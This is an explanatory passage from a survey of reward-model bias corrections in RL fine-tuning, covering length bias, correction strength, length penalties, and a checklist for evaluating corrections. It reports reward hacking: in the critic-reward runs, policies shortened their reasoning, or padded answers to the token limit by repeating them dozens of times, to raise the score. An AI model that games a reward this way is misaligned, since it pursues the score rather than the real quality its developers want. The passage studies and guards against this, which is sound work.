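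One practical test of calibration used each reward model to choose the best of several sampled responses. After calibration, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Pooled correlation was a poor guide to these results because the choice depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

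The survey covers 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five show a drop in true quality in at least one setting, though in two of them it appears only in the re-test. Another 12 evaluate a trained policy and report an improvement, but don't report changes in a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measures confidence in the trained policy's responses.

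The researchers conclude that no surveyed method has the evidence needed to show that it worked. Some of these corrections may well have worked, but the measurements needed to confirm it are missing.

### A correction that fails in both directions

The strength of a reward correction can matter as much as whether to apply one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the strength while keeping the scoring model fixed in *Unlocking the Critic*. Their scoring model was a critic, a network that reads a response and predicts whether it will be correct. PPO normally uses a critic only to calculate advantages. They trained one on about 563,000 maths responses with known outcomes, froze it, and used its score at the end of each response as the reward.

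The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that hit the token limit. Most of this drop was justified because accuracy also fell, from 92% to 14%. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, length and score still had a correlation of −0.43, which Li and colleagues treat as bias.

One correction estimates the length bias separately for correct and incorrect responses, then averages the two estimates. Suppose correct responses score 0.85 on average but only 0.70 in a certain length band, and incorrect ones score 0.25 on average but 0.17 in that band. The deviations are −0.15 and −0.08, with a mean of −0.115. Subtracting that mean raises every score in the band by 0.115, so correct responses there now average 0.815 and incorrect ones 0.285. This preserves the difference between correct and incorrect responses, whereas a simple regression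 on length would have removed part of it.

A critic can be well calibrated even if its scores show a length trend within each group. For example, if a critic can see only length, and 90% of short responses and 20% of long ones are correct, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated. But long correct responses would score lower than short correct ones. Such a score is still a problem as a reward, because the policy can raise it by writing less.

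Four training runs used the score directly, each after subtracting a different portion of the estimated length curve. Correction strength is the spread of the correction within a group of responses, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
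|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy shortened its reasoning and became less accurate. With the strongest correction, its accuracy first rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with verified answers, and then lost all of that gain. By the end, 97% of its training responses reached the token limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about two at the start. The drift in length reversed because a single curve can't fit both correct and incorrect responses. After the correction used in the final method, longer correct responses still scored lower, but longer incorrect ones now scored higher.

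The 16% run looks best, but it was stopped after 141 steps and may not have had time to decline. Because the runs differ in duration, the exact relationship between strength and length is uncertain.

A ranking test on stored responses would not have revealed the problem. The score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 95.9% of the time before the deployed correction and 94.1% after it.

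Li and colleagues stopped the drift by turning the corrected score into a pass or fail. Scores above the threshold all earn the same reward, so small length effects no longer matter for most responses. Three runs of 310 to 378 steps kept response length within 13% of its starting value, and one that they tested on four benchmarks averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO. With the threshold but no length correction, responses became 20% shorter within 100 steps. Even with both, the method gradually passed too many responses, and by step 300 the share that passed was about five percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

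### Length penalties and choice of phrasing

A length penalty can also change the wording of correct answers. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many sentences allow a longer and a shorter phrasing, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote", and a rule-based checker accepted both. The reward was 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence and 0 otherwise, minus $\lambda$ per token.

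With a drift penalty $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original model's odds of choosing the short phrasing over the long one by

$$e^{\lambda \Delta / \beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. If the original model is evenly split and the short phrasing saves one token, then with $\beta = 0.04$ a penalty of 0.03 raises the share of short phrasings to 68%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%. With no drift penalty, the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

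Clark and colleagues trained 24 models for 500 steps each, using four values of the length penalty weight $\lambda$, with and without a drift penalty, and three seeds per setting. Without the drift penalty, even the smallest length penalty led the policy to drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. With the drift penalty, the shift was more gradual. People use both forms and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are harder to predict.

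The preference also spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of the four unrelated constructions tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the drift penalty.

With neither penalty, the share of short phrasings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. A developer who ran only one seed could have mistaken this random drift for an effect of the reward.

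Clark and colleagues suspect that pressure to be brief helps explain why recent models' writing can be hard to follow. They found that all nine frontier and near-frontier models in their study used more rare word combinations than people do. The training experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model use more of these combinations, but it doesn't show that this happened in those nine models. The study also didn't test how well readers understood the text.

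### A practical checklist

Most of these checks also apply to generation-based rewards. The theory applies directly to DPO's implicit reward, which can replace $\tilde{R}$. When the reward is the probability that the policy itself gives to a reference answer, the reward changes during training, so the proofs don't apply as written, but comparing the trained policies is still informative.

| Check | With a generation-based reward |
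|---|---|
| Train from the same starting point with and without the correction. If that costs too much, use each reward to pick the best of several samples. | Applies. With a reference answer, pick among reasoning traces. |
| Measure quality with something other than the reward, such as an answer checker or human raters who don't know which policy wrote what. | Applies. The perplexity of the reference answer doesn't count, because the reward optimises it. |
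| Track length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and also formatting, repetition and phrasing. | Applies. Track the length of the reasoning trace too, since it can collapse. |
| Correlate reward with length within each prompt and, where outcomes are known, separately for right and wrong answers. | The check within prompts applies. The second part requires responses or traces with known outcomes. |
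| Compare the spread of the reward before and after the correction, and repeat the test with the spread matched. | Applies. Dividing by length shrinks the reward, which changes the effective drift penalty. |
| Try several strengths. If a partial correction beats both none and the full one, the full one is too strong. | Applies to adjustable penalties. Plain division by length has no strength to vary. |
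| Estimate the correction on a second audit set and see whether the outcome changes. | Applies only if the correction is estimated from data, which length normalization is not. |
| Use at least two starting models from different families, and several seeds for each. | Applies. |
| Keep training past the first peak in accuracy, and repeat the checks as the policy changes. | Applies. Trace length may fall early and recover later. |
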